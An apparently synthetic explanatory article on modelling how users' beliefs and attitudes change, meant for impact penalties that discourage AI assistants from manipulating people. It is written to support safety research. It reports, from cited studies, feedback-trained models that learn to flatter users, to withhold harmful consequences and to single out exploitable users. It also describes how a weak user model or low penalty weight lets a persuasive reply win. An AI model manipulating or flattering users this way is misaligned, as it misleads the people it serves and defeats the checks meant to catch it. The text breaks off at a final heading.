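# Psychological theories of attitude change as parts of hand-built user models

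## What a penalty on changing people's minds needs from a user model

Attitude change is a field of social psychology that studies how messages, arguments and repeated exposure alter what people believe, like and choose. The field offers many effect sizes and a few formulas that are useful in AI safety. An AI system that talks with millions of people will change some of them, and a developer may want to penalize that change in training. The developer can do this with an impact penalty, which is an amount subtracted from the system's objective for side effects, in this case changes in people. To calculate it, the developer needs a user model, which predicts how a person's state of mind changes from one message to the next. In a hand-built user model, a researcher writes the equations from theory and published findings. The alternative is to use machine learning to fit the whole model to records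 of behaviour.

Suppose a user called Ines has read that intermittent fasting lengthens life, that researchers dispute the claim, and that she gives it a probability of 0.30. Over six weeks she discusses it every few days with an AI assistant. The assistant's developer trains it on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and on how often they come back.

### How a reward for approval can favour changing the user

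Ines is hardest to please while she is undecided. Praise for fasting irritates her on some days and caution irritates her on others, so her ratings are mixed whatever the assistant replies. If she were convinced, she would give replies in favour of fasting a thumbs-up nearly every time, and she would have a reason to come back each morning. If training adds up the ratings over all six weeks, a policy (a rule for choosing replies) that converts her early can outscore one that leaves her undecided, even if its first replies get bad ratings and nobody at the developer intends to change her mind.

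Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the argument with a toy case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob dislikes conspiracy content and scores his first exposure to it at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores the same content at +100 from then on. If a system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is zero after the second exposure and positive from the third. The best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to convert him, although Bob originally wanted never to see such content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

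Recommender systems can have the same incentive. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some tastes produce more engagement than others, because they are stronger or because more content exists for them. In their simulation, a recommender that learned to maximize long-run engagement scored 7.49, while one that considered only the next choice scored 5.71. Judged by the users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the other 1.99. They designed the simulated users so that this incentive would exist, so the results show that a long-horizon learner acts on the incentive when it is present, but not how often it is present with real users.

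For language models, the nearest evidence also comes from simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the setting most like Ines's, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives higher ratings later if they try it and enjoy it. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences, and the users' chance of taking the harmful step rose greatly. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic.

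Real people do reward agreement, though. *Sycophancy* means excessive agreement or flattery by an AI system. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model whose training included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback had probably amplified the problem, while tests with a small number of users had looked good because those users liked the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.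 A thumbs-up from Ines doesn't show whether the assistant has informed her or won her over.

### The penalty, and the part of it that nobody observes

The usual form of an impact penalty comes from work on agents that should, for instance, cross a room without breaking a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the task reward a weighted deviation from a baseline state. With a user in place of the vase, this becomes:

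objective = task reward − β × d(x, x₀)

Here x is the user's state under the assistant's policy, and x₀ is the state the same user would have reached under the baseline. The baseline is the course of events against which the developer measures change, such as having no assistant at all, though the choice has its own pitfalls. The distance d(x, x₀) is the size of the shift the policy induces, and β is the weight of the penalty on that shift.

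Suppose a one-sided reply would get 0.9 units of approval from Ines and shift her by 0.50, while a balanced reply would get 0.6 and shift her by 0.05. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the one-sided reply scores 0.40 and the balanced one 0.55, so training favours the balanced reply. With β = 0.5, the one-sided reply scores higher, at 0.65 against 0.575. It also scores higher at β = 1, at 0.70 against 0.55, if the user model wrongly predicts that it would shift her by only 0.20, so a bad user model can undo the penalty just as a low β can.

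A developer could also forbid large shifts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses the same kind of distance as a limit. The gap between the user's expected preferences under the policy and under the baseline must stay under a cap at each step and within a budget over the whole interaction. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty because a strict limit can block what the task requires. For example, an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, which is irreversible. Both the limit and the penalty need x₀, so the choice between them matters less here than it might seem.

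Nobody ever observes x₀. Ines lives through only one version of the six weeks, and before the developer releases a new policy, neither version has happened. A randomized experiment can estimate the average induced shift in a group by assigning half the people to talk with the assistant and comparing the average opinions of the two halves. It does not show what Ines herself would have believed, and a developer can hardly run a new experiment for every policy tried in training. The developer therefore needs a model to predict x₀. The developer runs the model twice from Ines's starting point, once on the messages the assistant would send and once on what she would encounter under the baseline, and takes the distance between the end points. An error common to both runs, such as a wrong guess about how the newspapers will affect her opinion, may largely cancel out.

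Even x is an estimate. Kanwal and Tran treat both beliefs and preferences as hidden variables that a system must infer from behaviour, feedback and language. The developer could ask Ines, but the question can affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the example that people view a medical treatment more favourably when its description gives the survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate.

### Belief, attitude and preference

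"Changing someone's mind" can mean changing at least three things, and a builder needs to know which one an equation describes. A belief is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 1; Ines's belief about the effects of fasting is 0.30. An attitude is how favourably she evaluates something, such as fasting itself, on a scale from against to for. A preference is what she would choose among options, such as a fasting plan over three ordinary meals. In recommender models, a preference is a vector, or list of numbers. The model multiplies each number by the matching number in an item's vector and adds the products to predict her rating of that item.

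Belief, liking and behavior don't always change together. Ines may decide that fasting probably works, go on disliking it, and still sign up because her husband has. Kanwal and Tran therefore keep a belief state and a preference state in separate variables that can influence each other. Carroll and colleagues, in the paper with the conspiracy example, put everything that affects a person's evaluations (preferences, beliefs and emotions) into one "cognitive state". That is convenient for proving results about incentives, but a builder who wants to use published findings will do better with separate variables, because an experiment that measured liking provides no estimate of how much a probability changed.

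The penalty also needs a scale for measuring how far a belief has moved. One such scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the person gives a claim. A probability of 0.30 has log-odds of ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85, and a probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, so an assistant that moves Ines from 0.30 to 0.50 has moved her by 0.85. A move from 0.79 to 0.99 is the same 0.20 in probability but 3.27 in log-odds. This fits the common intuition that it takes much more evidence to make someone nearly certain than to change which way they lean. Log-odds are also convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale for someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence.

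### Hand-built models and learned ones

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a few hand-written equations to simulate a user who can become convinced of a falsehood. She starts with a belief of 0.50 in a true claim. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion drawn at random in proportion to her current belief, the chatbot answers with a report, and she updates by Bayes' rule, trusting that the chatbot is impartial. Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, a step of 0.41 in log-odds, so she becomes 99 per cent sure that the claim is false after receiving twelve more reports against it than for it. This hardly ever happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens in about half of the simulated conversations with a chatbot that always picks the report most agreeable to her latest opinion, whether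 true or invented.

A hand-built model lets researchers change one assumption and run it again. When Chandra and colleagues restricted the chatbot to true reports, false certainty became rarer but did not disappear, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Such a model needs no usage records, so it can run before a product has any users, and critics can read every assumption in it. But its results hold only for people who update their beliefs as the equations do, and the study involved no human participants.

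A user model can also be learned from data instead of built by hand. In the recommender study, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on histories of what a recommender had offered and what users had picked, without specifying how preferences change. It predicted users' next preferences nearly as well as a method given the true dynamics. The researcher therefore doesn't have to know the psychology, but must still specify how a preference turns into a choice, and the network must extrapolate to policies absent from its records. Carroll and colleagues also expect that preference changes which run through beliefs about the world might take a lot more data to capture. This is a difficulty in Ines's case, because the logs would hold what she typed and how she rated the answers but seldom how probable she thought the claim.

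Nobody can look up a real user's true preferences, so the study tested the network on simulated users. Their dynamics were adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences, which meant the test still relied on a hand-built user model. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) objects that the study never discusses whether people's choosing their own preferences is relevant to recommendation.

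Curmei and colleagues propose a more careful method for building such models. The builder states a psychological effect and reviews the evidence for it, writes it as an equation, derives testable predictions by proof or simulation, and compares these with data from a deployed system. Besides mere exposure, they apply the method to operant conditioning, in which people do more of what has brought them good experiences. Their equation moves a user's preference towards content that was better than expected and away from content that was worse. In simulation, this makes users' ratings rise and fall in long waves. Curmei and colleagues know of no such waves in the psychological literature, so either the equation is faulty or recommenders create a situation that psychologists have not studied.

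Only data could settle which. They acknowledge that they did not carry out the fourth step, and they don't claim that their equations would fit real users well. The third step is still useful, because they use it to criticize an earlier model in which repeated recommendation makes a user's interest in one kind of content grow without bound, which no real interest does.

### Reading a published effect

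Most findings that a builder might use are reported as effect sizes. Suppose a psychologist randomly assigns 50 people to discuss fasting with an assistant and 50 to discuss something else, then has everyone rate fasting from 0 to 100. The averages are 56 and 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 20. The effect size d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, 6/20 = 0.30. A similar measure, g, corrects for d being slightly too large in small samples. Here g is 0.298, and with ten people per group it would be 0.287. Researchers use these measures to compare studies that use different scales. A user model needs the change in points, so its builder has to multiply d by the standard deviation. A d of 0.30 means six points in this study, but three points in one where the standard deviation is 10.

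A confidence interval shows how far sampling error could have moved an estimate from the true value. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of its 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the experiment above runs from about −0.09 to 0.69, so the result is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the estimate. With 500 people per group, the interval would run from 0.18 to 0.42.

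Heterogeneity is real variation of an effect between studies, beyond sampling error. Say a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, finds an average d of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.25 between the true effects in different studies. If those true effects follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie between −0.19 and 0.79, and about one in nine is negative. The confidence interval around the average can be very narrow at the same time. A builder who copies only the average and its interval will be confident about the mean of past studies and may be badly wrong about the next setting. (Many papers report I² instead, the percentage of the observed variation that comes from real differences.)

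Pooled averages tend to be too high as well. Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, and a small study needs a large effect to look striking, so published small studies tend to report larger effects. A small-study correction uses this pattern to adjust the average. For example, if three studies with standard errors (the typical sampling error of an estimate) of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 report d = 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, pooling them with the usual weights gives about 0.37. A straight line through the three points gives a corrected estimate of 0.10 at a standard error of zero, the value one would expect from an enormous study. The correction can lower the estimate too much, because small studies sometimes have effects that really are larger, for instance when they use a stronger treatment.

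A multi-lab replication avoids much of this guesswork. Many laboratories run the same protocol, usually with the analysis fixed in advance, and publish whatever they find. Suppose a study of 40 people found d = 0.60, and twenty laboratories then repeat it with 100 people each and together get d = 0.05, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. A builder should start from 0.05.

### What a builder must know about an effect

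To use an effect in a penalty, the builder has to know its direction, its size, how it changes with repeated exposure, how it varies between people, and whether it holds outside the laboratory. An effect that replicates can still be useless without this information.

The user model has to get the direction of each effect right, because effects combine. If two messages push Ines in opposite directions and cancel out, a model with one of the signs wrong will predict a large shift where there was none. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) argues that measures of AI influence should record both the direction and the size of a change in belief, and its classification includes people who move away from the AI's position.

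The developer can correct some errors in the size of a user model's predicted effects by adjusting β, the penalty's weight. If the penalty is proportional to the shift in attitude, doubling every predicted effect is the same as doubling β, so the developer can lower β to compensate. Adjusting β can't correct a model that overstates the effect of repetition relative to argument, because training would still discourage repetition too much relative to argument.

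How an effect accumulates over repeated conversations can matter more than how large it is in one conversation. Suppose Ines has twenty conversations, and the first moves her by 0.05 in log-odds. If every conversation adds the same amount, her probability goes from 0.30 to 0.54. If each adds half as much as the one before, it ends at 0.32. An experiment with a single session cannot distinguish these two patterns.

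An average can hide the people a penalty most needs to protect. In a simulated therapy setting, Williams and colleagues found that their model learned to identify exploitable users and behave badly only with them, even when they made up 2 per cent of the population. If each of those users shifts by 2.0 in log-odds and nobody else moves, the average shift is only 0.04, so a penalty on the average would barely change. In a worse case, simulated by Chandra and colleagues, a fully sycophantic chatbot drives users to certainty of the truth or of the falsehood with equal probability, so the mean belief stays at 0.50. Compared with a baseline of no conversation, the expected belief is unchanged, though almost everyone's own belief has moved. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on expected states for preferences, and if a developer applied it to beliefs, it would not prevent this outcome. The user model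 has to predict a spread of outcomes, and the penalty has to measure each person's distance from the baseline before averaging.

Validity outside the laboratory is the hardest of the five to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that a range of laboratory studies have measured changes in belief after people interacted with AI systems. It also finds that AI-generated content tends to be more persuasive when people have had longer and more personal contact with the system, which suggests that a brief experiment would understate the effect on Ines. But an experiment could also overstate it, because a paid participant reads each message to the end, and Ines, on her phone in the sixth week, may not.

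## Writing the basic rule for how a message changes a belief

Bayes' rule is the obvious starting point for modeling how a user updates beliefs, because it describes someone who uses evidence perfectly, and researchers have measured how far real people depart from it.

Let H be the claim that fasting lengthens life, and let E be a message that Ines has just read, such as a summary of a trial with a favourable result. Bayes' rule gives P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and an equation of the same form holds for the claim being false. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E):

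P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The left side is her odds after the message, and the last bracket is her odds before it. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

posterior log-odds = log likelihood ratio + prior log-odds

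Ines starts at a probability of 0.30, which is −0.85 in log-odds. If she is three times as likely to meet such a summary when the claim is true as when it is false, the message adds ln 3 = 1.10. Her log-odds become 0.25 and her probability 0.56.

Each message's likelihood ratio has to account for what she has already heard. If the assistant describes the same trial again the next day, the second summary has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because she would expect to hear it again whether or not the belief is true. A model that adds 1.10 for every mention counts the same trial repeatedly.

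In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a more flexible version of the rule, to measure how people's updating differs from Bayes' rule:

posterior log-odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × prior log-odds

The inference slope, a, is the share of the evidence that a person adds, and b is the share of their earlier belief that they keep. A Bayesian has a = b = 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the trial summary adds only 0.55 to Ines's log-odds and raises her belief from 0.30 to 0.43. A value of b below 1, which psychologists call base-rate neglect, pulls her belief towards 0.50 regardless of the message.

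Outside the laboratory, a builder usually can't separate the slope from the likelihood ratio. If a message moves Ines by 0.55, she may have given half weight to a likelihood ratio of 3 or full weight to one of 1.73. This often doesn't matter, because the model needs only the product, which an experiment can estimate directly. The slope matters when the builder gets the likelihood ratio from somewhere else, for instance by grading the studies the assistant cites.

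### Laboratory estimates of the two parameters

Researchers estimate a and b with experiments in which simple arithmetic gives the likelihood ratio. In a typical experiment, two thirds of the cards in deck A carry an X and the rest an O, and in deck B the proportions are reversed. The experimenter picks a deck at random, draws cards from it, and asks people how probable it is that the cards came from deck A. Each X doubles the odds of deck A and each O halves them. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a sample of eight X's and four O's, the correct probability was 0.94, but the median answer was 0.70. With forty X's and twenty O's, the correct probability was above 0.99999, and the median answer was still 0.70.

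If both decks are equally likely at the start, the prior log-odds are zero and b drops out, so these experiments can measure a on its own. The averages depend a good deal on how the evidence arrives:

| How participants saw the evidence | Inference slope a | Weight on the prior b |
|---|---|---|
| Together, samples of all sizes | 0.20 (0.38 with pay for accuracy) | 0.60 (0.43 with pay) |
| A single card | 0.70 (0.86 with pay) | not measured |
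| One after another, with a new answer each time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The slope is lowest for large samples because people respond mainly to the proportion of X's and too little to the number of cards. A builder who applied the top row's 0.20 to single messages would make the modeled users far too stubborn.

The bottom row is closest to a conversation. It summarizes eight papers, whose estimates vary a lot between experiments, from 0.25 to 1.23 for a and from 0.51 to 1.88 for b. With the averages, a = 0.53 and b = 0.88, the trial summary takes Ines from 0.30 to 0.46. Her log-odds rise by 0.68, of which 0.10 comes from b alone and would have occurred even if the message had contained no evidence.

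This effect is small for one message but accumulates. Twenty messages with no evidence in them would take Ines from 0.30 to 0.48. If each message instead had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of fasting, her belief would settle at 0.86, where each message adds as much as the discounting of her earlier belief takes away. Someone who began at 0.90 would fall to 0.86 after reading only favourable evidence, whereas a Bayesian would approach certainty. The choice of b therefore largely determines the model's prediction for the sixth week, but participants in these experiments saw short sequences of cards in one sitting. A cautious builder would also run the model with b = 1, and would apply a lower b only to messages that bear on the claim.

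Two further findings don't fit a rule with constant a and b. First, when b is below 1, the rule gives the most recent message the most weight. Several experimenters have found this, but others have found that the first signals in a sequence also count for more than those in the middle. Second, in several experiments a third to a half of participants didn't change their answer at all after a signal, so a model that gives everyone a slope of 0.53 may get the average right but describe very few people accurately.

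### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Most of these experiments used fairly strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) point out that earlier researchers had run more than 500 experimental conditions of this type, and that none used a signal less than 60 per cent accurate, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5. They recruited 500 people online and showed them cards drawn from a green or a purple deck. The cards varied across 16 strengths of evidence, from a log likelihood ratio of 0.02 to one of 3.00.

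People over-inferred from the weak cards and under-inferred from the strong ones. A power rule fits the averages well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here means the size of the log likelihood ratio. People switch from one error to the other at an accuracy of 64 per cent, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. When the cards gave very weak evidence, people responded as if it were twice as strong as it was.

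Augenblick and colleagues attribute this to imprecise perception. People sense the strength of evidence only roughly, so they adjust their impression towards the strength they are used to. As a result, they overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. In the model, the exponent is the variance of the strengths a person expects, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in perception. An exponent of 0.76 means the noise variance is about a third of the variance in expected strengths. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were closer to Bayes' rule for both weak and strong evidence, as the model implies if they perceive strength more precisely.

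The table shows what this means for a person who starts at 0.50 and sees one piece of evidence.

| Likelihood ratio | Bayesian | Slope fixed at 0.53 | Power rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.554 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.642 | 0.720 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.830 | 0.883 |

No single slope reproduces the last column. Raising the slope to 0.86 would fit the third row but would still predict less than half of the weakest message's measured effect. This error is a problem for a penalty on an AI assistant, because an assistant that talks to someone every few days mostly supplies weak evidence, such as an anecdote, a favourable adjective, or a mention of somebody who tried it.

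Suppose Ines reads twenty independent messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05. A slope of 0.53 moves her belief from 0.30 to 0.42, Bayes' rule moves it to 0.53, and the power rule moves it to 0.72. If the assistant put the same evidence into one message, the power rule would move her belief only to 0.50. An assistant trained with a penalty on a user model that follows the power rule would therefore learn to put its evidence in one message, while an assistant trained without the penalty could gain influence by spreading the evidence out.

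However, nobody has shown that people behave this way over six weeks. In another part of the experiment, Augenblick and colleagues showed participants three cards at once and found that they responded too little to the number of cards. Applying the power rule twenty times may therefore overstate the total. Setting b = 0.88 as well lowers the result from 0.72 to 0.65.

The pattern seems to hold beyond card games. Testing it elsewhere is difficult because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of, say, a goal in the tenth minute. Augenblick and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the squared changes in a belief until the truth is known. For a Bayesian, the expected total equals the initial uncertainty p(1 − p), where p is the starting belief, so it is 0.25 for someone who starts at 0.50. If a clue should move that person to 0.60 but they go to 0.70, they have to make a larger correction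 when the clue turns out to be misleading, and the expected total rises to 0.29. An average total above the initial uncertainty therefore indicates overreaction, even if the strength of the clue is unknown.

They applied the test to over five million transactions in a sports-betting market and over four million daily prices of stock-index options. Prices moved too much long before the outcome, when each day's news is only weakly informative, and too little shortly before it, when news is highly informative. Market prices combine many traders' beliefs and attitudes to risk, so these results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The version Augenblick and colleagues published in 2025 adds a more naturalistic experiment with the same result.

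Other features of the task also change the slope. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, argue that people overreact more when the environment is complex. In an experiment in Fan, Liang and Peng's *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2022), participants reacted too little to signals when inferring a hidden state of the world, and too much when forecasting a future outcome from the same signals. The same article might then change Ines's belief too little about whether fasting lengthens life and too much about how much weight she will lose by spring. A builder should take the slope from experiments on the same kind of judgment that the model has to predict.

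### How trust in the source enters the likelihood ratio

In a card experiment, the composition of the decks determines the likelihood ratio. When an assistant tells Ines that fasting lengthens life, the likelihood ratio depends on how far she trusts it. Suppose she gives a probability r to the assistant being reliable on this subject, meaning that it endorses the claim if the claim is true and not otherwise. If it is unreliable, it endorses the claim with probability q whether or not the claim is true. Then:

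likelihood ratio = [r + (1 − r) × q] / [(1 − r) × q]

With r = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, as in the first example, and Ines goes from 0.30 to 0.56. If she thinks the probability that the assistant is reliable is only 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and she goes to 0.39. At r = 0.9, the ratio is 19 and she goes to 0.89. If Ines thinks an unreliable assistant would agree with anything its user seemed to want, then q = 1, and with r = 0.5 the ratio falls to 2, because an endorsement that might be flattery is weaker evidence.

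Her trust also changes when she hears the claim. With r = q = 0.5 and a prior of 0.30, a reliable assistant would have endorsed the claim with probability 0.30 and an unreliable one with probability 0.50. Hearing the endorsement therefore lowers her trust from 0.50 to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, even though it raises her belief in the claim. If the assistant then makes another claim that she also thinks 0.30 probable, the likelihood ratio is 2.2 and her belief rises to 0.49 instead of 0.56. If she had started at 0.90 on the first claim, her trust would have risen. So a user model that covers many conversations needs a second variable for trust in the assistant, which updates along with the beliefs.

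Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris, Jens Koed Madsen and other psychologists have developed such Bayesian models of testimony, often with expertise and trustworthiness as separate variables. Separating the two is useful for an assistant, because Ines may think the assistant knows the research well but also suspect that it wants to please her.

A likelihood ratio close to 1 can explain why someone barely responds to evidence that others find overwhelming. In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book on political persuasion, Coppock (2019) imagines climate sceptics who believe with probability 0.01 that climate change is real. They read a scientific report that the earth is warming, which they think scientists would publish with probability 0.99 if climate change were real and 0.98 if it were not. Bayes' rule then raises their belief from 0.0100 to 0.0101. Their inference slope is 1, so all of their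 resistance comes from distrust of the scientists.

The example also shows the danger of this approach, which is that Bayes' rule can produce any change in belief if the builder can choose r and q freely for each person. Someone who thinks a source is more likely to make a claim when the claim is false than when it is true has a likelihood ratio below 1 and moves away from the source's position, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. Coppock concludes that an experiment on persuasion can't refute Bayesian reasoning unless the researcher first restricts the likelihoods, for example by assuming that nobody takes evidence for a claim as evidence against it. A builder faces the same problem and can deal with it by measuring trust before the message, for example by asking people how often they think the assistant would endorse such a claim if it were false.

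### Averaging instead of adding

The log-odds rule needs a claim that is true or false. Ines's attitude to fasting, which might be 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, isn't the probability of anything. The main alternative for attitudes is a weighted average. In the psychologist Norman Anderson's information integration theory, a person combines their present attitude A with the position m that a message expresses:

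new attitude = (w₀ × A + w × m) / (w₀ + w)

Here w₀ is the weight of the present attitude and w is the weight of the message. Hunter, Danes and Cohen, who compared mathematical models of attitude change, describe a special case in which a person moves a fixed fraction of the distance to the message each time. If Ines is at 40, the message is at 70 and the fraction is one tenth, she moves to 43.

Averaging and adding differ most clearly for people whose attitude is already more favourable than the message. Someone at 80 who reads the same mildly favourable message moves *down* to 79 under averaging, but would move up under adding. (Grether's rule with b below 1 can also move a believer down after weak favourable evidence, because it too discounts part of the earlier position.) Averaging also predicts that people who disagree will converge if they read the same messages, while adding keeps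 the distance between them constant on the scale where the addition takes place.

The weights determine how an attitude changes over repeated messages. If Ines moves a tenth of the remaining distance with each of twenty messages, she ends at 66. If each message instead adds to the weight of her attitude, starting from w₀ = 9 and w = 1, the first step is again from 40 to 43, but each later step covers a smaller fraction of the remaining distance, and she ends at 61.

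Averaging can follow Bayes' rule. Political scientists often use what Coppock calls the normal-normal model, in which a person estimates a quantity and both their prior belief and the evidence are bell curves. Suppose Ines thinks fasting adds one year of life, with a standard deviation of two years, and a study she trusts reports three years, with a standard error of one. Bayes' rule weights each estimate by its precision, which is one over the variance. The weights are 0.25 and 1, so her new estimate is (0.25 × 1 + 1 × 3)/1.25 = 2.6 years. A study reporting half a year would rightly lower her estimate, even though it is evidence that fasting works. A builder should therefore add log-odds when the belief is about whether a claim is true, and average when it is about how large something is.

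The choice is less clear for attitudes, because nobody can say what the true value would be. No theory settles it, so the best guide is experiments on how people with different initial attitudes respond to the same message.

### Do opponents and supporters move by the same amount?

The largest body of evidence on this is about political opinions. Coppock (2022), in the published version of *Persuasion in Parallel*, uses randomized experiments to argue that people on both sides of an issue move in the direction of the information they receive. The hypothesis of parallel updating has a strong form, in which everyone moves by the same amount, and a weak form, in which nobody moves the opposite way. Coppock accepts that small differences between groups often refute the strong form, but says they rarely matter politically.

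The 2021 draft draws on 23 survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, immigration, the minimum wage and free trade. In the basic design, a random half of the participants receive an argument or evidence, and then everyone answers questions about the policy. Coppock reports that a newspaper article, a video or a summary of a scientific finding usually moves opinion by about five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation. None of the experiments found one group moving towards the message and another moving away. The effects shrink over the following days, which matters for setting decay but not for the first step.

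An experiment by Coppock and two colleagues used a Wall Street Journal article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a flat tax. Participants then rated the policy from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited through an online job market, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats. All four effects are in the direction of the article, but the last has a standard error of 0.20 and is consistent with no effect.

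These results are a problem for averaging with equal weights. Republicans already liked the flat tax more, so they were closer to the senator's position and should have moved less. In the online sample they moved about twice as far, and the difference of 0.59 has a standard error of only 0.25. The builder could repair the model by giving the article more weight among Republicans, who may trust the senator more. But the builder would then have to measure weights for each group, and the simple rule would no longer predict anything on its own.

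The additive rule for beliefs is harder to test with this evidence, because equal shifts in log-odds aren't equal shifts in percentage points. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds moves someone at 0.50 to 0.60, a gain of 10 points, but moves someone at 0.90 only to 0.93, a gain of 3. For both to gain five points, the first person would need an addition of 0.20 and the second 0.75, almost four times as much. A rule that predicts equal shifts in percentage points therefore conflicts with one that predicts equal shifts in log-odds.

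The two rules are nearly impossible to distinguish in the middle of the scale. Adding 0.20 to the log-odds raises a belief of 0.50 by 5 points and a belief of 0.70 by 4, and a survey experiment would need thousands of people to detect a one-point difference between groups. The rules' predictions differ noticeably only when one group is close to unanimous.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 88 to 98 per cent among Republicans and from 30 to 81 per cent among Democrats. Coppock notes that Republicans had little room to rise and that their change may be just as impressive. In log-odds, the increase was 1.90 for Republicans and 2.30 for Democrats, a fairly small difference compared with the fivefold difference in points. Converting to log-odds doesn't always even out the changes, though. Support for same-sex marriage grew between 2001 and 2017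 by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, or about 1.3 and 0.9 in log-odds. These polls offer only a rough comparison, because they measure shares of a group, not one person's probability, and nobody controlled which messages people saw.

For a belief that starts between about 0.2 and 0.8, a builder can reasonably treat Coppock's typical five points as adding roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in log-odds for one persuasive article. The builder needs separate evidence to apply this rule to beliefs close to 0 or 1. For attitudes, it is simpler to add the same number of points for everyone and stop at the ends of the scale, at least until someone finds an attitude for which averaging predicts better.

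### The debate over parallel updating

In 2023 Coppock invited five political scientists to discuss the book in an online chat but did not take part in the argument. The transcript in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) therefore contains no replies from him, though drafts of the book address several of the objections.

The most serious one concerns group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. Coppock excludes them from the hypothesis because learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill tends to raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. Eunji Kim objects that most persuasive messages in today's media contain such cues, and John Sides asks how much of politics is left once they are set aside. Coppock concedes that the distinction between cues and content can be blurred. The flat-tax article identified its author as a Republican,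 but Coppock argues that it worked mainly through its content. James Druckman defends Coppock by citing experiments in which content still mattered when cues favored the opposite position.

A user model has to handle both kinds of message. If the assistant tells a million users that one party favours a policy, half may move up by 0.2 and half down by 0.2. The builder can represent this with a likelihood ratio above 1 for one group and below 1 for the other. An estimate from experiments on arguments alone would predict the wrong direction of change for half the users.

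Diana Mutz asks how parallel movement could produce consensus, since two groups that move together stay as far apart as before. Andrew Little adds that they may drift further apart if they see different information. Coppock's claim that the other side is not lost is compatible with both points, because it is about whether arguments have any effect and doesn't require the gap to close. In a note to the 2021 draft, he suggests that group cues and differences in what people see are the main reasons groups disagree in the first place. This matters to a developer because an assistant that chooses different messages for different users can drive them apart even if they all follow the same updating rule.

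Sides also thinks the polls are evidence against the book, because American parties have moved in opposite directions on many issues. Coppock discusses one such case, abortion, and replies that the polls interview different people each year. Partisans may have changed their minds about abortion, or people with firm views on abortion may have changed parties. He relies on experiments because polls can't show which happened. But Sides points out in the same discussion that field experiments are likely to find smaller effects than survey experiments.

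The critics disagree about what the experiments imply for theory. Druckman notes that Coppock neither measured nor varied people's motives, so the results can't rule out motivated reasoning. Coppock concludes from the parallel movement only that if people are Bayesians, they must interpret evidence in similar ways. Little asks how one could apply Bayes' rule to an attitude at all, a question nobody in the discussion answers.

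The most useful criticism for a builder may be Mutz's general one that researchers who run survey experiments seldom check whether participants believed the information before measuring whether it changed their opinion. An average shift of five points could mean that everyone accepted the article and gave it little weight, or that one reader in five accepted it and moved by 25 points. The equations above represent the first case as a low inference slope shared by all readers and the second as a likelihood ratio that varies with trust. The two cases lead to different predictions about what happens when the assistant becomes more trusted or its evidence improves.

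## Deciding whether depth of thought belongs in the model

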